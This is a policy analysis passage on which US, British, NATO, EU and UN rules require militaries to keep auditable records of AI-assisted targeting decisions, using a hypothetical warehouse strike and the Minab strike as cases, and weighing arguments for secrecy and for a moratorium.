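The best-known US rule is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon reissued in 2023. As Oliverio reports, it requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. But the directive applies only to weapons. Software that points out targets may count as part of a semi-autonomous weapon if engineers have built it into one, but a platform like Maven, which helps a staff decide what to attack, is probably not covered. The directive also doesn't specify a standard record for individual attacks.

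The Pentagon's "traceable" principle, one of five it adopted for AI in 2020, covers combat and non-combat uses, so it includes decision support. Relevant personnel are supposed to understand the technology and how developers made it, with the help of "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources and design documents. In the warehouse case, an auditor could use these documents to learn who labelled the classifier's training pictures and who chose the ranking weights. But the principle would not require anyone to keep a record of the officer's screen or the four-line summary.

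The standing of the 2020 principle is now uncertain. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and for the department to be able to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It treats responsible AI mainly as a matter of avoiding models with ideological "tuning" and suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use. No public order appears to have withdrawn the 2020 principle, so it probably still formally applies, but with much less weight. The 30-day target also makes a rule on keeping old models more urgent, because investigators can't re-run a model unless someone has saved it.

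General records law fills part of the gap. The Federal Records Act requires US agencies, including the military, to preserve adequate documentation of their decisions for periods that the National Archives approves. This surely covers a target folder, but it is less clear whether it covers a prompt, or a model-generated draft summary that nobody filed.

Britain's main policy is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), which applies to AI across the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces. Project teams must assess a system's ethical and safety risks and document their work throughout the system's life. These rules bind the ministry's own staff, who also do most of the checking. Like the American principle, the rules mainly produce evidence about the system, and they set no general period for keeping the inputs and outputs behind a particular decision.

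NATO adopted a principle of "explainability and traceability" in 2021. Its members agreed that AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, with reviews by NATO or national authorities. The principle is a political commitment, and each member largely decides what it means in practice.

Documents of this kind could help explain why a classifier confuses grocers' trucks with army trucks, but they would not show what an officer saw on a particular morning. Any rule requiring a record of what the officer saw is more likely to be in a command's operating procedures or a targeting manual, which armed forces rarely publish. The absence of such a rule from public policy therefore doesn't prove that Central Command has none.

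### The European logging duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act (2024) comes much closer to what an investigator needs. Once the duty takes effect, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lives. For systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data, the Act lists the minimum contents of the log:

- when each use began and ended
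- the database that the software searched
- the input that produced a match
- the people who verified the result

Companies that supply high-risk systems and organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. National authorities can ask to see these logs.

If this list applied to buildings instead of faces, it would cover much of the warehouse decision, including the target database, the satellite image and the reviewing officer, but not the unread lease. Six months would also be too short a time to keep the records. The imagined inquiry interviewed the officer after eight months, and the Pentagon had not published its findings on Minab almost nine months after the strike.

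These rules do not bind armies. The Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because EU member states remain responsible for their own security. A company that sells one product to both police forces and armies may have to build logging into it for the police. An army could then receive the logging function without any duty under the Act to switch it on.

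### International talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers decision support as well as weapons. Under the declaration, endorsing states should make the methods, data sources and documentation behind military AI auditable by their own defence personnel, which is nearly the same as the Pentagon's principle. The declaration is not legally binding and gives outsiders no right of access. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) criticises this and similar initiatives for abstract language about "responsibility" that may obscure duties states already have.

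Human Rights Watch wrote that briefing for informal talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, which the UN General Assembly had arranged in a resolution the previous December. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, describe these UN discussions as a new forum. Delegates can discuss targeting software there without first deciding whether it is a weapon, but informal exchanges cannot create binding duties.

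States have spent much longer on autonomous weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 members. On 4 September 2026, the group adopted elements for a possible agreement. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the group's definition, which covers combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

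A decision-support system whose user must approve each target seems to fall outside that definition, but the boundary is unclear. Aurel Sari, who wrote the EJIL: Talk! post, points out that sensors and analysis software in a network might count as parts of a weapon merely because they can contribute to an attack. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair also told delegates that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed to do. On that reading, a platform that normally waits for approval might be covered if it could also send targets straight to a weapon.

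Even for weapons, the GGE on LAWS struggled to agree on traceability. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, said that states must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law, but it included no duty to log anything or to keep logs. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records complaints from participants that previously agreed language on traceability was missing. The language was back by July 2026. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC describes a paragraph in the new draft that required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and urges states to keep it.

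In the last week of talks, the chair said that some delegations thought terms in one paragraph, apparently this one, lacked an agreed legal meaning. The chair had therefore added explanations of them (United Nations, transcript of the *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The chair had also cut another paragraph, probably the one on investigating incidents, down to the essentials "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

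A strong traceability duty probably did not survive. When the chair presented the final report a week later, the summary included measures on accountability and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects, but it did not mention traceability. The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Austria's complaint at the same meeting that important paragraphs had gone and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. In a paper summary reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Rain Liivoja notes that the group repeatedly failed to agree even on requiring weapons to be "adequately predictable".

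The treaty's review conference made the next decision in November. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had argued that the September text, though it did not reflect all the progress made, was enough to start negotiating a binding treaty. Seven countries proposed starting those negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The conference decides by consensus, so any one country can block a proposal, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker outcome. The delay matters less for decision support because the text had never clearly covered it.

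A pledge of human control need not require any records. After the US and Chinese presidents met in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The warehouse officer's two-minute approval would satisfy such a pledge even if the state kept no record of it.

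| Text | Does it cover decision support? | What people must record | Who can check | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Mostly no; it covers weapons | Evidence for tests and reviews of the weapon | Pentagon officials | Yes, within the department |
| US "traceable" principle | Yes | Methods, data sources, design documents | Relevant Pentagon personnel | As policy; standing uncertain |
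| Britain's JSP 936 | Yes | Risks and assurance work over a system's life | Mainly the ministry's own staff | Yes, within the ministry |
| NATO principle | Yes | Nothing specific | NATO and its members | Politically |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Not in exclusively military use | Automatic event logs, for at least six months | National authorities | Yes, by law, once in effect |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Methods, data sources, documentation | Each state's own defence personnel | No |
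| CCW elements of 2026 | Not clearly; they concern weapons | No logging duty in the December 2025 draft; final wording on traceability weaker or absent | Each state, through its own mechanisms | No |

Of these texts, only the AI Act fixes a minimum period for keeping logs.

### Who can refuse, and who cannot see

Human Rights Watch distinguishes opacity in the technology itself from "institutional" opacity, which includes classification and proprietary secrets. A force can still keep classified evidence, but classification restricts who may read it. A military investigator with the right clearance might see the whole warehouse record while the victims' families see none of it. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified documents, and the government can ask a court to exclude evidence as a state secret. Outsiders therefore get redacted copies at best,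 like those that news organisations obtained by suing over the Barisha and Kabul strikes.

Some governments also protect suppliers' secrets. Turkey told the expert group that nothing in its final report should require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, find that the group's framework places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous capabilities. For now, a military has to get most of its access to this material through contracts. If the contract for the ranking software did not cover inspection of the weights, even the military might be unable to explain the warehouse's score of 0.91.

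Companies may be unable to see what a military customer does on a classified network. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that any use of Claude in the strike would not have crossed the company's "redlines", because a human made the final decision. But Amodei did not know how US forces had used Claude, and a supplier without that knowledge cannot independently check whether its customer obeyed the terms of use. It may also hold no prompts or outputs to give an investigator, in which case only the military can preserve them.

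When allies share a system, its records may belong to several countries. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, and the work on a single target might involve an American satellite image, a Dutch analyst's notes and software on an alliance server. Intelligence services generally let the country that supplied a piece of information decide who else may see it. An investigator might therefore need permission from several governments, and a national court cannot compel a foreign government to give it. Dutch investigators faced a similar difficulty over a 2015 Dutch air strike in the Iraqi town of Hawija, which set off explosions that killed dozens of civilians. The Netherlands had relied heavily on American intelligence about the target.

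### Congress and the travel budget

Legislators have an advantage over courts and journalists because they control funding. On 10 March 2026 a White House spokesperson said that the Defense Department would release a full report on Minab, but by late June it had not. According to Amnesty, the Senate Armed Services Committee then approved a version of the annual defence bill that would limit the travel funds of the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, until he released the Minab investigation. He would also have to release investigations of two cases of civilian harm in Yemen, and the full, unedited videos of US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific.

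The limit the committee voted for would bind the Pentagon only if it passed the full Senate, survived negotiations with the House of Representatives and was signed by the president. The threat of it had not got the Minab findings published by 26 November, five months after Amnesty reported the committee's move.

Congress had tried this before, when the defence act of December 2025 held back a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the armed services committees received unedited video of the boat strikes. Six months later, the videos were on the Senate committee's list again. The committee may have been seeking wider release this time, but the repeated demand suggests that threatening the travel budget gives Congress only modest leverage.

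Releasing the Minab report would also not necessarily reveal what AI contributed. Amnesty has asked for the investigation to consider this, but a report could cover it in a paragraph. Maven's logs, saved screens and prompts would be better evidence, and none of Amnesty's conditions would require the Pentagon to preserve them. An order to keep those files is more urgent than an order to publish, because Congress can demand publication next year but cannot recover deleted logs.

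### A moratorium, and the case for secrecy

Proposals for stronger duties vary widely in ambition. Horan and colleagues call for stronger technical standards and continuous legal review of systems that engineers have materially modified, which would suit software that developers update every few weeks. Human Rights Watch wants states to develop common practices for auditing, reporting and reviewing attacks afterwards, and accessible ways for victims to obtain redress.

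Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 organisations, call for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Meanwhile, they want states to disclose what part AI plays in their use of force. The moratorium would last until states met several conditions. Systems could not rely on unreliable data or on data gathered in violation of human rights. Their speed and scale would have to stay within what users can mentally handle, so that approval does not become automatic in practice. All systems would also have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

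The advantage of this proposal is that, before using the system, a force would have to show that it could reconstruct a decision, instead of discovering the gaps after a strike. But "explainable" has no agreed test. No current language model would reliably pass a test that required a faithful account of why it produced its output, so the moratorium could last many years. If a plausible paragraph were enough, almost any model would pass and the condition would be worthless. The phrase "basis for targeting decisions" is also unclear. It would certainly cover a ranked list of nominations, but it might not cover a map that displays old database entries, even though an old entry reportedly caused the error at Minab.

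Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance with a moratorium, because they would need to know whether AI had contributed to a given target. US officials could not or would not say whether it had, even for the 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a student. A moratorium would therefore depend from the start on some of the records it is meant to produce.

Armed forces have good reasons to resist publication. An enemy could learn a system's weaknesses from its records, and an ally whose secrets leak may stop sharing them. Governments also want flexibility, because a list of required fields written for image classifiers in 2020 would have left out prompts, which matter for language models. Russia told the review conference's preparatory committee that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions on autonomous weapons, and that states should choose their own forms of human control.

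Secrecy is a reason to restrict who reads a record and when, but a much weaker reason not to keep one, because a force can classify a file and still show it to a cleared inspector or a congressional committee. The need for flexibility is a better argument against detailed international rules than against a basic duty to save the inputs, outputs and approval, whatever form the technology takes.

The need for speed is a stronger objection to requiring a full record before an attack when a missile launcher is about to move. Human Rights Watch replies that a military should not choose a fast system and then use the resulting time pressure as an excuse for skipping precautions. This is persuasive for planned strikes but less so for the launcher, because its crew decides when it moves. A rule could let staff complete the launcher's file after the attack but require a full file beforehand for every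 building on a list they had months to prepare.
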